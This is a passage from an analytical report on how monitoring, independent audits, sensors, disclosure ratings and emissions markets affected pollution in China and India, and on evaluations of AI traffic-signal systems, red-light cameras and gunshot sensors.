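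That reduction seems hard to reconcile with the small citywide effect that Yang and colleagues found. One likely reason for the difference is that the two studies measured different changes. Most cities in the first two waves of automation already had manual monitors, so automation changed how they measured pollution. The 177 cities in the other study had no systematic monitoring before. The extra enforcement in those cities also reached 10 to 15 kilometers from a monitor, an area at least ten times as large as the 3-kilometer circles. In the sample, 40 percent of firms were within 10 kilometers of a monitor.

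The 3 percent figure could still be too high. If factories moved from cities with many monitors to cities with few, pollution would fall in one group and rise in the other, and comparing the two would count the same factories twice. Paper and chemical plants along the Yangtze did move between cities, but over several years, and the study's satellite data end less than three years after the monitors started operating.

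### When neglect cancels the gain

A difference in pollution between places near monitors and places farther away can't show whether total pollution fell. Suppose a quarter of residents live near monitors and pollution starts out the same everywhere. The table gives four ways in which pollution near monitors could end up 3.2 percentage points lower than elsewhere.

| Change near monitors | Change elsewhere | Average change for residents |
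|---|---|---|
| −5.2% | −2.0% | −2.8% |
| −3.2% | 0 | −0.8% |
| −2.4% | +0.8% | 0 |
| −1.6% | +1.6% | +0.8% |

The gain disappears if pollution elsewhere rises by the difference multiplied by the share of residents near monitors. Here that is 3.2 × 0.25 = 0.8 percent. A smaller rise cancels the gain when fewer people live near monitors. If 5 percent of residents did, a rise of 0.16 percent would be enough, and a satellite study could easily miss it.

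Zou's results resemble the second row, but with days instead of neighborhoods, because pollution fell on sampling days and did not clearly rise on other days. The results from the 177 Chinese cities resemble the first or second row. The Yangtze case may belong in the last row, if moving the factories did more harm upstream than the targets did good. The small citywide effect of automation is compatible with any of the first three rows.

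A factory that installs a treatment plant adds no pollution elsewhere on the river, but one that relocates takes its pollution with it. Large factories can't relocate quickly. He and colleagues found no sign through 2007 that polluting firms were avoiding the areas just upstream of stations, but they did find signs of this in later data. An evaluation that ends after two or three years may therefore report a gain that later shrinks.

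Monitoring may make officials work harder or only redirect them. In the 177 cities, the number of firms facing action over air pollution rose from fewer than 2 per city each year to about 23. Enforcement against water pollution and solid waste did not change significantly near the monitors, so there was no sign that inspectors had abandoned that work. By contrast, the simplest version of the multitask model has a fixed number of inspectors, so each visit to a monitored factory means one fewer visit elsewhere.

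Finally, the same pollution does more harm where more people breathe it. Strict rules under the US Clean Air Act pushed dirty industry out of large population centers, so fewer people breathed its smoke even if the factories emitted as much as before. Moving factories up the Yangtze, by contrast, exposed more people. Monitors usually stand where many people live, so focusing on the air around them is not necessarily wasteful.

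An average can also improve while some residents become worse off. Yang and colleagues note that more developed areas have more monitors, so city dwellers and people with higher incomes benefit most from targeted cleaning. Chen, Kahn and colleagues (2018) found that the move upstream on the Yangtze exposed more poor residents to heavy pollution. In *Rural-Urban Inequality in Pollution Control in China*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a 2006 rule that reduced sulfur dioxide emissions overall. For every 1 percent that a district had to cut, emissions fell by 0.71 percent less in its rural counties than in its urban ones, and the rate of illness was 0.35 percent higher. The rural counties showed no sign of gaining output or jobs in return.

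## Tests of automated readings, auditors and public disclosure

A monitor's readings can also be wrong about the air right beside it if the people who handle them benefit from low numbers. Governments have tried to prevent this by automating the readings, changing who pays the auditors, and publishing more of what regulators know. Researchers have tested these reforms in China and India, mostly with randomized trials. Better data seem to have reduced pollution mainly where someone could face consequences for high readings.

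### Automated air stations in China

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, studied how reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometers across) changed when Chinese cities automated their air monitoring. Cities switched on different days, so the researchers could compare readings just before and after each switch, in 654 separate regression discontinuity designs. Reported concentrations rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher.

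Changing the equipment would not itself make the air a third dirtier, and the readings rose in city after city on different dates, so the earlier reports were probably too low. If the automated readings are right, the old ones showed only about 74 percent of the pollution (1 ÷ 1.35). A city that cut its pollution by a quarter around the time of the switch would have seen no improvement in its official figures.

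The jump alone can't show whether officials had cheated or the old instruments read low. In the working-paper version, Greenstone, He and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. This pattern is consistent with cheating, since officials there may have found it harder to meet their targets honestly, but poorer cities may also have had worse equipment.

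Automation also led residents to search online more for face masks and air filters, and such searches strongly predict purchases. People had apparently bought too little protection because the official numbers understated the danger. Accurate readings can therefore help residents even if the air gets no cleaner.

Automation has not permanently solved the problem. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) report in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that station readings in some Chinese cities later improved while satellite readings did not.

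### Auditors whom the factory does not pay

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about $480 on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800. Many auditors evidently saved money by skipping some of the measurements.

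*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of a different arrangement, run with the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random half of these, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the rechecks got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter got $800, and the least accurate quarter got $700.

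Auditors didn't know which readings the colleges would recheck, so the surest way to match the second reading was to take the first one honestly. Auditors earned nothing extra for finding a factory clean or dirty. But the formula averaged the differences over several pollutants, so an auditor could offset an understated reading with an overstated one.

Under the old system, auditors often reported less pollution than factories emitted. In the factories that kept that system, auditors reported that 7 percent exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but rechecks found that 59 percent did. Auditors placed 73 percent of factories just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, but only 19 percent of the rechecks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

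The reform cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked in both groups of factories at the same time reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. This suggests that the incentives, rather than better auditors, reduced the false reports.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories in both groups. This survey was independent because nobody used it to pay or punish the auditors. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the drop in air pollution was smaller and not statistically significant. For biochemical oxygen demand, a drop of 0.30 standard deviations would be about a third of the average level in the rechecks.

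A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the overall reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They believe the extreme readings are genuine, because those factories had a record of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

The trial can't show which part of the package mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, so the bonus probably helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Rechecks, for instance, would do little if factories could still hire auditors known for leniency. In January 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks as official policy, according to 3ie, an organization that supported the research.

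### Penalties and officials' judgment

Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest fifth of the readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator kept the harshest ones, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for factories far above the limit, so a factory slightly above it had little to fear from an honest report.

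The same team tested more frequent inspections alongside the audit trial and published the results in 2018. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) draws on that work to describe how officials used their powers. Severe penalties were difficult to impose, so officials imposed them rarely and unpredictably, and the penalties did not rise smoothly with the size of the violation.

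Officials' priorities had some merit. They put pressure on the factories that polluted most, and average pollution fell once auditors reported truthfully on those factories. But officials gave the many ordinary violators little reason to improve, even when the data became more accurate.

### Sensors with and without penalties

Even an honest auditor visits a factory only about three days a year, by appointment. Sudarshan (2023), in *Monitoring Industrial Pollution in India*, says tests made on these visits show how plants perform at their best. A sensor in the chimney avoids this problem by measuring continuously. Some sensors measure how much the smoke dims a laser beam, and others measure the electric charge that passing particles induce in a probe. Technicians convert the signal into an amount of pollution by comparing it with manual samples, typically nine. Single readings are noisy,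 but field tests in Surat showed that the errors cancel out over many readings.

Continuous data also make it possible to measure total emissions, which are a much better indicator of harm to neighbors than concentration. India usually limits the concentration of particles, to 150 milligrams per cubic meter of smoke. A factory that emits 300 milligrams per cubic meter for 10 hours a month breaks this limit. One that emits 100 for all 720 hours complies, but with the same flow of smoke it puts out 24 times as much pollution.

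Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India*, tested whether such data reduce pollution when the penalties stay the same. Factories around Surat, a textile center, installed sensors in phases, in random order. Each week, the regulator sent automatic messages to the five factories with the worst readings, if those readings exceeded the limit. A factory that stayed among the worst five got a letter after two weeks, a meeting after three and an inspection after four. The researchers found no difference in emissions between factories that reported their data to the regulator and those that did not yet.

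The researchers offer two explanations. The comparison factories were also installing sensors, which may have made them more careful. And the regulator could not punish anyone based on a sensor reading, because the law accepted only samples taken in person. J-PAL's *The Impact of an Emissions Trading Scheme on Economic Growth and Air* concludes that the sensors alone had no impact. But both groups were getting sensors, so the trial is better evidence about the effect of sending the data to the regulator than about the effect of having a sensor in the chimney.

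In 2019 the regulator began using the readings to run a market in pollution permits. It required 318 large coal-burning factories around Surat to have sensors and randomly selected 162 of them for the market. Each permit allowed a factory to emit one kilogram of particles during a period of four to six weeks. The regulator gave out 80 percent of the permits free and auctioned the rest, and factories could then trade them. If a factory ended a period without enough permits, the regulator deducted twice the maximum permit price from its deposit for each missing kilogram.

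Factories in the market emitted 20 to 30 percent less than those under the old rules, according to Greenstone, Pande and colleagues. (Their estimates are in logarithms, and an exact conversion gives 16 to 27 percent.) The factories held enough permits to cover their emissions 99 percent of the time. They cut emissions without spending noticeably more, partly because many already owned the necessary equipment but had not been running or maintaining it, according to a case study posted by the University of Chicago. The researchers estimate that the market cost factories 11 percent less than the old rules would have for the same level of emissions.

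The market limited total emissions instead of concentration, and at the same time made fines automatic and let factories trade. The regulator also lowered the overall cap from 280 tons a month to 170 after the sensors showed the original cap was too loose. Automatic fines without trading might have reduced pollution just as much, though probably at a higher cost.

### Weak points in the Surat readings

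The emissions estimates come from the same sensors that determined the fines, so they are not an independent measure. Factories in the market had much more reason to make their sensors read low than the comparison factories did.

The market's designers anticipated that factories might switch their sensors off. When data were missing, the regulator assumed high emissions, and it assumed higher ones as the gaps grew. After the COVID-19 lockdown, many factories were still closed and sent no data, so the formula counted pollution they had not produced. As a result, 37 factories would have broken the rules in a single period. The formula could not detect this mistake, but officials corrected it by granting extra permits after the factories petitioned the regulator.

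The sensors also can't distinguish fine particles, which penetrate deep into the lungs, from coarse dust. Nearly every factory has a cyclone, a cheap device that spins particles out of the smoke. It removes 60 to 90 percent of all particles by weight but at most 40 percent of the fine ones. Suppose a factory emits 70 kilograms of coarse dust and 30 of fine particles. A cyclone that catches 64 kilograms of the coarse dust and 6 of the fine particles would cut the indicator by 70 percent but the fine particles by only 20 percent. If factories complied mainly by running their cyclones more, residents gained less than the readings suggest.

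They probably still gained. The researchers estimate that the lives saved by expanding the market would be worth at least 25 times the costs. Even a quarter of that benefit would be about six times the costs.

An earlier market in Chile, also meant to reduce particles, used a much worse indicator. Because the government could not measure emissions well, it regulated the capacity of factories' boilers. A factory got no credit for filtering its smoke or burning cleaner fuel, which ruled out the cheapest ways to reduce pollution.

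### Rating cities on what they publish

Chinese law requires city governments to publish information about factories' emissions, inspections and air quality, but many publish only part of it. VoxDev's *Increasing government transparency reduced pollution violations and improved air quality in China* (2025) describes a trial in 50 cities. A Chinese environmental organization publicly rated 25 of them, chosen at random, on how much of the required information they disclosed, not on how clean their air was. The researchers compiled the same ratings for the other 25 but did not publish them.

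The rated cities' scores rose by about seven points more than the others' in the first year. Over the next five years, their air pollution was 8 to 10 percent lower than in the unrated cities. Factories exceeded emissions limits on 37 percent fewer days, and the improvement came from the quarter of firms that had previously violated the limits most often. City governments carried out 90 percent more inspections.

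In the multitask model's terms, disclosure and enforcement seem to have been complements. Perhaps officials who have to publish their city's inspections are embarrassed to have few. A city could not have raised its rating by faking low pollution, although its officials had other reasons to want low readings. The trial had only 25 cities in each group, so a few unusual cities could have influenced the result.

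Online searches for "haze" and "environmental pollution" did not change in the rated cities, and the researchers conclude that the governments enforced the rules more strictly without much public pressure. The searches are weak evidence of low public pressure, because people can complain to an official without searching online first. The rise in inspections is more direct evidence that the governments changed their behavior.

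### How the effects compare

The four randomized trials measured different things, so the table can't rank them.

| Reform | Change in reporting or enforcement | Change in pollution | Source of pollution data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors, Duflo and colleagues | False reports of compliance down about 80% | 0.21 standard deviations lower | Researchers' own survey |
| Sensor data sent to regulator, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2020) | Automatic warnings, but no new penalties | None detected | Manual samples and smoke ratings |
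| Emissions market, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) | Permits covered emissions 99% of the time | 20–30% lower at factories | The sensors that determined fines |
| Public rating of cities, VoxDev | Inspections up 90% | 8–10% lower in city air | Measurements of city air |

The market's effect looks about three times as large as the rating's, but it is a reduction in chimney emissions rather than in pollution in the air people breathe. Industry produces about a third of the fine-particle pollution in and around Surat. If every industrial plant there cut its fine-particle emissions by 20 to 30 percent, fine-particle pollution in the city's air would fall by about 7 to 10 percent, similar to the improvement in the rated Chinese cities.

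### Designs an AI-run service could borrow

None of these trials involved an AI system. Fines don't deter software, but they do worry a company that sells signal-control software to a city, and they might worry the department that runs it. If a city collects pedestrians' waiting times but only displays them on a dashboard, nobody is penalized when the waits get longer, as with the sensor data in Surat before the market.

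The audit reform seems the easiest to copy. A vendor that chooses and pays the evaluator of its own software is repeating the arrangement Gujarat had before the reform. A city could instead assign evaluators at random, pay them from a common fund, and have a second team recheck a random fifth of the crossings. Random visits would also be hard for software to predict, unlike the published calendar of the American air monitors. The city should exclude the results of some visits from both the calculation of the vendor's pay and the software's training data, so that they remain an independent measure.

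The Surat rule for missing data would suit traffic signals too. If a controller counts a detector that stops reporting as a long queue instead of an empty road, a broken detector won't improve its measured results. But the controller might give green time to a street closed for repairs, so someone needs the authority to overrule it, as the regulator did for the closed factories.

For goods such as comfort and trust, a disclosure rating might work better than rechecks because it doesn't require measuring them. Another body could rate city departments on whether they publish their software's objective, its known failures and the complaints they receive. VoxDev cautions that transparency works when the public or other levels of government have the interest and the tools to hold officials accountable. The rating would probably have little effect in a city where residents and the council ignored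 it.

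## Evaluations of traffic signals and red-light cameras

AI systems now choose the timing of some traffic lights, so software does the optimizing instead of an official. Developers and cities using these systems report that drivers wait much less, but they have published little about how the systems affect anyone else. Red-light cameras are simpler and detect a single violation. Researchers have counted all kinds of crashes around these cameras, and those counts provide better evidence about harms that an indicator leaves out.

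### How software picks the next green light

*SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) describes a system of the same name that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built to control traffic signals in Pittsburgh. Video cameras detect vehicles near the stop line and farther back. The software groups these vehicles into clusters, each a waiting queue or a group of cars traveling together. It then searches up to 120 seconds ahead for the order of clusters that would cause the least total delay. The software at each intersection sends neighboring intersections a forecast of how many cars are coming from it, and can revise its schedule every second.

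Suppose eight cars are waiting on a main road and two on a side street. The main road needs 16 seconds of green, the side street needs 4, and changing the lights takes 5. If the main road goes first, the two drivers on the side street wait 21 seconds each, or 42 in total. If the side street goes first, the eight drivers on the main road wait 9 seconds each, or 72 in total. The software gives the main road the green light first because the total wait is shorter.

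Suppose six pedestrians also want to cross the main road. They need 12 seconds and can cross only while the side street has a green light. If they counted as much as drivers, letting the main road go first would cause 168 seconds of total delay (8 × 21) and letting the side street go first would cause 136 (8 × 17), so the side street should go first. But Surtrac's objective covers only vehicles, so it still lets the main road go first. Smith and colleagues kept the signal controller's minimum green times and other safety limits but raised its maximum green times, so the software could make people on the other street wait longer than before.

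Google's Green Light uses driving data from Google Maps, rather than detectors in the street, to infer how each signal is timed. It then suggests changes, such as moving a few seconds of green from one approach to another. According to Google Research's *Green Light*, city engineers review each suggestion and can put it into effect in as little as five minutes. The signal then follows the new plan until somebody changes it. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* reports that Green Light optimizes only for fewer stops by personal vehicles.

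### Nine intersections in Pittsburgh

Surtrac's developers tested it in 2012 at nine intersections in East Liberty, a Pittsburgh neighborhood. They drove the 12 busiest routes through the area 13 times in March, under the old timing, and 13 times in June, under Surtrac. Weighted by traffic, average travel time fell by 26 percent, waiting time by 41 percent and the number of stops by 31 percent. Travel time fell most at midday, by 33 percent, and least in the evening, by 18 percent.

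The old timing was a fairly strong baseline. Eight of the intersections had plans from early 2011 that engineers had optimized for the rush hours with standard software. Traffic was also about 5 percent heavier in June, so lighter traffic can't explain the improvement. But three or four drives in each period of the day is a small sample, and more than the signals changed between March and June. Switching the system on and off on randomly chosen days would be a stronger test.

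Some drivers lost time. At midday, 11 of the 12 routes improved, but only 8 did in the morning, late afternoon and evening. A system that minimizes total delay will make some drivers wait longer if enough others benefit. The developers didn't test the less busy routes, whose few drivers add little to the total delay.

The developers also report a 21 percent reduction in emissions, the outcome the project's funders cared about. They derived this figure from fuel consumption calculated with a standard model, not from air measurements. The estimated saving is 247 gallons of fuel a day for 29,940 vehicles, or about one fluid ounce per vehicle.

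### Who measures Green Light

Google's early figures for Green Light are up to 30 percent fewer stops and up to 10 percent lower emissions at intersections. The carbon emissions estimate is based on intersections where Google had coordinated neighboring signals, and it uses a model that treats all traffic as one type of vehicle. Google still called these "early numbers" in *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) repeats them in its report on the pilot that Vancouver began in July 2026. About 20 cities had joined by then. Google doesn't charge them and usually measures the results itself.

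Boston used Green Light's suggestions at 114 intersections and worked with INRIX, a traffic-analytics company, on a separate evaluation. According to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*, delay fell by an average of 13.5 percent and unnecessary stops by 20 percent at the newly retimed intersections. The best sites had about a third fewer stops, so Google's figure of "up to 30 percent" is fair for those sites but well above the average.

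This check doesn't show how much the AI contributed. Boston's engineers also retimed 81 signals in the ordinary way that fiscal year, and the city doesn't compare the two groups. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that his own system reduced stops by as much as 30 percent in Birmingham, Michigan, but he gives that figure little weight because the town's signals ran on fixed schedules that nobody had updated recently. Most of the first 70 Green Light intersections also lacked adaptive control.

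The choice of sites could also inflate the measured gain. Boston used Green Light at congestion hotspots. If the city picked some of them during an unusually bad month, delay there would probably have fallen even without Green Light. This effect, called regression to the mean, matters even more for red-light cameras.

Changing a signal's timing can also make traffic worse. Google's researchers studied changes that engineers had made to signal cycles in ten cities with more than 9,900 intersections and found that many of the changes increased delay. Seattle reversed one of Green Light's suggestions because it brought no net benefit. These failures are a good reason to measure delay after every change, which Green Light does within two weeks.

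### Hangzhou's place in the ranking

The most ambitious claims come from China. A 2025 study in *Nature Communications* of the country's 100 most congested cities estimates that adaptive signals cut trip times by 11 percent in peak hours and 8 percent at other times. Researchers can observe how long trips take with the new signals, but they have to estimate how long the same trips would have taken with the old ones. Estimating the savings in carbon emissions requires further modeling.

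Individual cities have made larger claims with less support. Alibaba's City Brain uses camera video and the locations of cars and buses to coordinate more than 1,000 signals in Hangzhou. CNN (2019) reported that Hangzhou had dropped from fifth to 57th among China's most congested cities, and that Alibaba credited City Brain. The president of Alibaba's cloud business had made the same claim at a company conference in 2018, according to Alizila's *Alibaba Cloud Launched ‘ET City Brain 2.0’ in Hangzhou*.

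According to the city's own figures, reported in China Daily's *Tech-savvy Hangzhou tries out new 'City Brain'* (2018), Hangzhou was among the three most congested cities in 2015 and fell to 48th within a year of the pilot's start in April 2016. But SHINE's *City makes congestion list* reports that the navigation company AutoNavi ranked Hangzhou eighth out of 60 cities for 2016.

CNN doesn't name the ranking that placed Hangzhou 57th. AutoNavi publishes a well-known ranking that has also covered 100 cities. South China Morning Post's *At 20km/h you are moving only slightly faster than a donkey* notes that Alibaba owns AutoNavi, and City Brain uses AutoNavi's data. If the 57th place came from AutoNavi, Alibaba owned both City Brain and the company that graded it, and both the system and the grade drew on AutoNavi's data.

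A congestion ranking would be a poor measure even from a neutral source. Hangzhou could fall 50 places without its traffic moving any faster if 50 other cities became more congested. New subway lines or limits on driving could also improve its position. Alibaba Cloud's *City Brain* reports more informative figures, though the company measured them itself. In one district, Xiaoshan, average speed on roads with automated signals rose by 15 percent and trips took 3 minutes less.

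City Brain shortens drivers' trips and also clears the way for emergency vehicles, which benefits people who may never drive. CNN reports Alibaba's claim that fire trucks and ambulances reach the scene in half the time. According to China Daily, their "efficiency" rose by 50 percent and they save seven minutes per mission. If efficiency means speed, that increase would cut their travel time by a third, not half.

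Shanghai's figures have a similar weakness because they come from a single intersection, where the city changed the lane arrangement as well as using software. An AI system identified the full parking lot at nearby Changhai Hospital as the main cause of congestion, and the city then introduced a lane that changes direction with demand. Traffic flow rose by 19 percent and average speed rose from 17.5 to 26.4 kilometers per hour, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026). The city planned to extend the system to 1,800 intersections by the end of October 2026.

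### Pedestrians, buses and extra traffic

Manchester's engineers often had reasons to reject Green Light's advice. Road Safety GB's *Our aim is to make the network run as efficiently and sustainably* (2023) explains that many signals in Greater Manchester deliberately favor buses or pedestrians, or discourage drivers from cutting through residential streets. A plan with fewer stops for cars could undo these effects. The engineers followed a suggestion at one junction, and traffic there improved by 9 percent in the morning peak and 18 percent in the afternoon. The region has about 2,400 signals, so this result is weak evidence about the rest.

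The rejected suggestions show that Green Light's objective conflicted with the city's and that engineers noticed before changing the lights, not that Green Light harmed anyone. Their review is a safeguard only if they have time to check each plan and know what the signal is for. Nobody can review a system like Surtrac this way, because it can change its schedule every second. The city would have to include pedestrians and buses in the objective or set limits in advance, as designers have done in the simulations that count people on foot.

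Google also avoided testing at intersections with bus lanes, bike lanes, trolleys or busy crossings, a product manager told Scientific American. This made harm less likely during the tests, but the results can't show what would happen at the intersections where cars compete most with everyone else.

Very little field evidence covers pedestrians. Neither the Surtrac test nor Boston's evaluation reports how long pedestrians waited. Smith and colleagues said they were still working on better service for people who press the crossing button. Pedestrians at these intersections may even have waited less if the signal cycles got shorter.

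Evidence on extra driving is just as limited. When driving gets faster, some people drive more or accept a longer commute, which transport researchers call induced demand. Scientific American raises this objection to Green Light but cites no measurements from its intersections. The 5 percent rise in traffic during the Surtrac test isn't evidence of induced demand either, because the system had only just started and the periods compared fell in different seasons.

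A small increase in driving could cancel the emissions saved by retiming traffic signals, because an extra trip causes emissions along its whole length. Suppose intersections account for a fifth of a trip's emissions and retiming cuts emissions there by 10 percent. Each trip then emits 2 percent less, and about 2 percent more driving would cancel the saving. Traffic would have to grow by 11 percent to cancel the saving at the intersections alone. An evaluation that measures only those intersections could easily miss a 2 percent increase in driving.

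### Cameras that record one violation

A red-light camera photographs vehicles that enter an intersection after the light turns red, and the vehicle's owner gets a ticket in the mail. The indicator is the number of violations, and the intended outcome is fewer deaths and injuries. Drivers trying to avoid fines do the optimizing here, rather than an AI system.

Cities have good reasons to target red-light running. *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* (Cohn, Kakar and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that 39 percent of urban crashes caused by drivers who ignore red lights or other traffic controls injure someone. In 2015, 27 percent of all US crashes did.

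But fewer violations don't necessarily mean fewer crashes. *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks* (Gallagher and Fisher 2017) models a driver who is close to the intersection when the light turns yellow. If stopping requires hard braking, which adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a rear-end crash that would cost the driver $20,000, the expected cost of stopping is $20. Without a camera, the chance of a $75 ticket might be 1 percent, for an expected cost of 75 cents, so a driver who sees no cross traffic keeps going. With a camera, the ticket is almost certain, so braking is the less expensive choice for the driver even though it raises the risk of a rear-end crash.

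Red-light cameras seem to reduce violations. Gallagher and Fisher cite a study that observed drivers at eight intersections and found that 67 percent fewer ran red lights in the eight months after cameras were installed. Most drivers who run a red light do so just after it changes, before the cross traffic has started to move, so stopping them prevents many violations but relatively few collisions.

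Tickets are a worse indicator than observed violations. In the year after Houston switched off its cameras, tickets at those intersections fell by 99.9 percent because the city had stopped photographing drivers, not because they had become more careful.

### Houston after the cameras went dark

Houston installed cameras at 66 intersections in 2006 and 2007 and switched them off in November 2010, after a narrow referendum vote. Officials had placed the cameras at intersections with many crashes. The shutdown made a useful natural experiment because voters removed all the cameras at once, for reasons that had little to do with recent crashes at any particular site.

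Gallagher and Fisher used police records of crashes within 200 feet of an intersection from 2003 to 2014. Their main analysis compares 32 of the camera intersections with 45 similar Houston intersections that never had cameras. They separate angle crashes, in which vehicles typically collide while crossing paths, from all others, including rear-end crashes. The table shows the estimated change after the cameras were turned off, relative to three comparison groups.

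| Comparison group | Angle crashes | Other crashes | All crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston intersections with similar crashes in 2008–2010 | +26% | −18% | −3% |
| Houston intersections with similar crashes in 2003–2005 | +10% | −9% | −3% |
| Dallas intersections that kept their cameras | +1% | −28% | −17% |

In the first comparison, cameras appear to have prevented angle crashes but caused crashes of other kinds. Without cameras, an average camera intersection in this group would have an estimated 1.3 more angle crashes and 2.0 fewer other crashes a year. The published version of the paper has nearly the same results, according to the American Economic Association's *You don’t have to put on the red-light cameras* (2020).

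The evidence that cameras prevented angle crashes is weaker than this one comparison suggests, because the 26 percent increase is significant only at the 10 percent level and almost disappears in the comparison with Dallas. The estimates for total crashes more consistently show no benefit, since all three are slightly or clearly below zero. But the main estimate has a standard error of 9.7 points, so it is compatible with anything from about 20 percent fewer crashes after the removal to 17 percent more. The cameras could still have prevented a modest share of crashes.

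A change in the type of crashes could save lives even if the number stayed the same. Before the program, 13.6 percent of angle crashes at the intersections in the main sample killed or definitely injured someone, compared with 7.0 percent of other crashes. At those rates, preventing 1.3 angle crashes a year avoids 0.18 fatal or injury crashes, and causing 2.0 other crashes adds 0.14, so the two effects nearly cancel.

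Direct estimates of the effect on injuries are inconclusive. After the cameras were removed, injury crashes fell by about 30 percent relative to other Houston intersections, which is barely statistically significant, and did not change relative to Dallas. Gallagher and Fisher calculate that the cameras would have had to reduce injury costs by 9 to 13 percent to justify their cost and the time drivers spent waiting. They estimate that the cameras increased injury costs by 12 percent, but the confidence interval extends to a 31 percent reduction.

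Cameras may also change who gets hurt. In 2018, red-light-running crashes killed 846 people in the United States, half of them pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles. If a camera replaces one injury from this kind of crash with one from a rear-end crash, the total stays the same, but more of the harm may fall on people in the cars that brake or follow too closely, which a pedestrian could reasonably prefer.

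The results also may not apply to the most dangerous intersections. Gallagher and Fisher dropped about half of the camera intersections for lack of a good match, and the dropped intersections averaged more crashes than the rest. Gallagher thinks cameras could work at places with many angle crashes year after year, but would rather redesign intersections, for example by building roundabouts.

### Why other studies found fewer crashes

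Researchers at Rice University had reached a much more favorable conclusion while the cameras were running. In *Report on the Effects of Houston-area Red Light Monitoring Cameras*, Loftis, Ksiazkiewicz and Stein estimated that a road approaching an intersection had about 28 percent fewer collisions if it had a camera for the full three years. They built a statistical model from crashes on 200 approaches to 50 intersections, accounting for weather, season and the general decline in crashes, and used it to predict what would have happened without cameras.

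All 50 intersections received at least one camera, so the model used earlier years and the approaches without cameras for comparison, rather than intersections outside the program. It also had to account for regression to the mean. Suppose an intersection averages 20 crashes a year but has 30 in 2003 by chance. If the city installs a camera there and crashes return to 20 the next year, a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute a 33 percent reduction to the camera.

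Something like this seems to have happened in Houston. Gallagher and Fisher found that the city had apparently chosen sites partly because they had unusually many crashes in 2003. They also picked the 66 most dangerous intersections of 2003 in San Antonio, which never had red-light cameras. Crashes there fell by about half by 2010, as they did at Houston's camera intersections. The Rice model's time trend would capture a decline shared by all approaches, but it might not capture a larger decline at the approaches the city had picked for their bad crash records.

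The Rice estimate is also less precise than it looks. The model predicts 1,438 collisions with cameras and 2,230 without them, a difference of 792, but the 95 percent ranges overlap (1,061 to 1,913 with cameras and 1,518 to 3,167 without). The prediction with cameras is very close to the 1,413 collisions that occurred, but the prediction without them couldn't be checked because nobody could observe the same approaches without cameras.

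Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. In the Rice study, a single camera reduced collisions only on its own approach. Before the program, approaches that later got cameras averaged 0.84 collisions a month, and the others averaged 0.68. An intersection with one camera would have had about 29 percent of its collisions on that approach (0.84 of 2.88 a month across four approaches). Reducing those by 28 percent lowers the intersection's total by only 8 percent, which Gallagher and Fisher's estimate can't rule out. But the Rice team found larger effects at the 19 intersections with more than one camera, so the difference in counting doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

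Other favorable results come from simpler comparisons. The Texas Transportation Institute found that red-light crashes fell by 25 percent at hundreds of Texas intersections after cameras were installed, according to Claims Journal's *Study* (2011). That figure covers only the crashes that cameras are meant to prevent and leaves out any increase in rear-end crashes. Houston's police later reported a large rise in collisions after the city removed its cameras, according to Streetsblog USA's *Crashes Doubled After Houston Banned Red Light Cameras* (2015). But crashes rose by a similar amount in those years at the Dallas intersections that kept their cameras.

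Reviews of the wider literature disagree too. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* summarizes one review that found fewer crashes with casualties, and another, by Erke, that found about 10 percent fewer right-angle collisions and 40 percent more rear-end ones. At an intersection with equal numbers of both, Erke's figures would mean a 15 percent increase in their total. Both reviews could be right, because rear-end crashes are less likely to injure anyone. The overview rates the first review's quality as moderate and Erke's as critically low, so these reviews support the claim that cameras reduce casualties somewhat better than the claim that they increase crashes.

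## Evaluations of gunshot sensors

Acoustic gunshot detection uses microphones and software to locate suspected gunfire and alert the police. About 170 cities use the main product, ShotSpotter. In Kansas City and Chicago, the sensors helped officers stop closer to the scene and collect more evidence, but shootings did not fall and police did not solve a larger share of them. In Chicago, answering the alerts also seems to have delayed the response to other emergencies.

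### From a bang to a patrol car

VerBruggen (2025), in *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*, describes how ShotSpotter works. Microphones on buildings and streetlights pick up loud, sudden sounds, and an algorithm estimates whether each one was gunfire. The software locates the sound from differences in when it reaches each microphone. Sound travels about 343 meters a second, so if one microphone picks up a bang half a second before another, the gun was about 170 meters closer to the first. The points that fit form a curve on the map. A third microphone gives a second curve, and the gun was where the two cross. More microphones reduce the error, which the company puts at no more than 80 feet.

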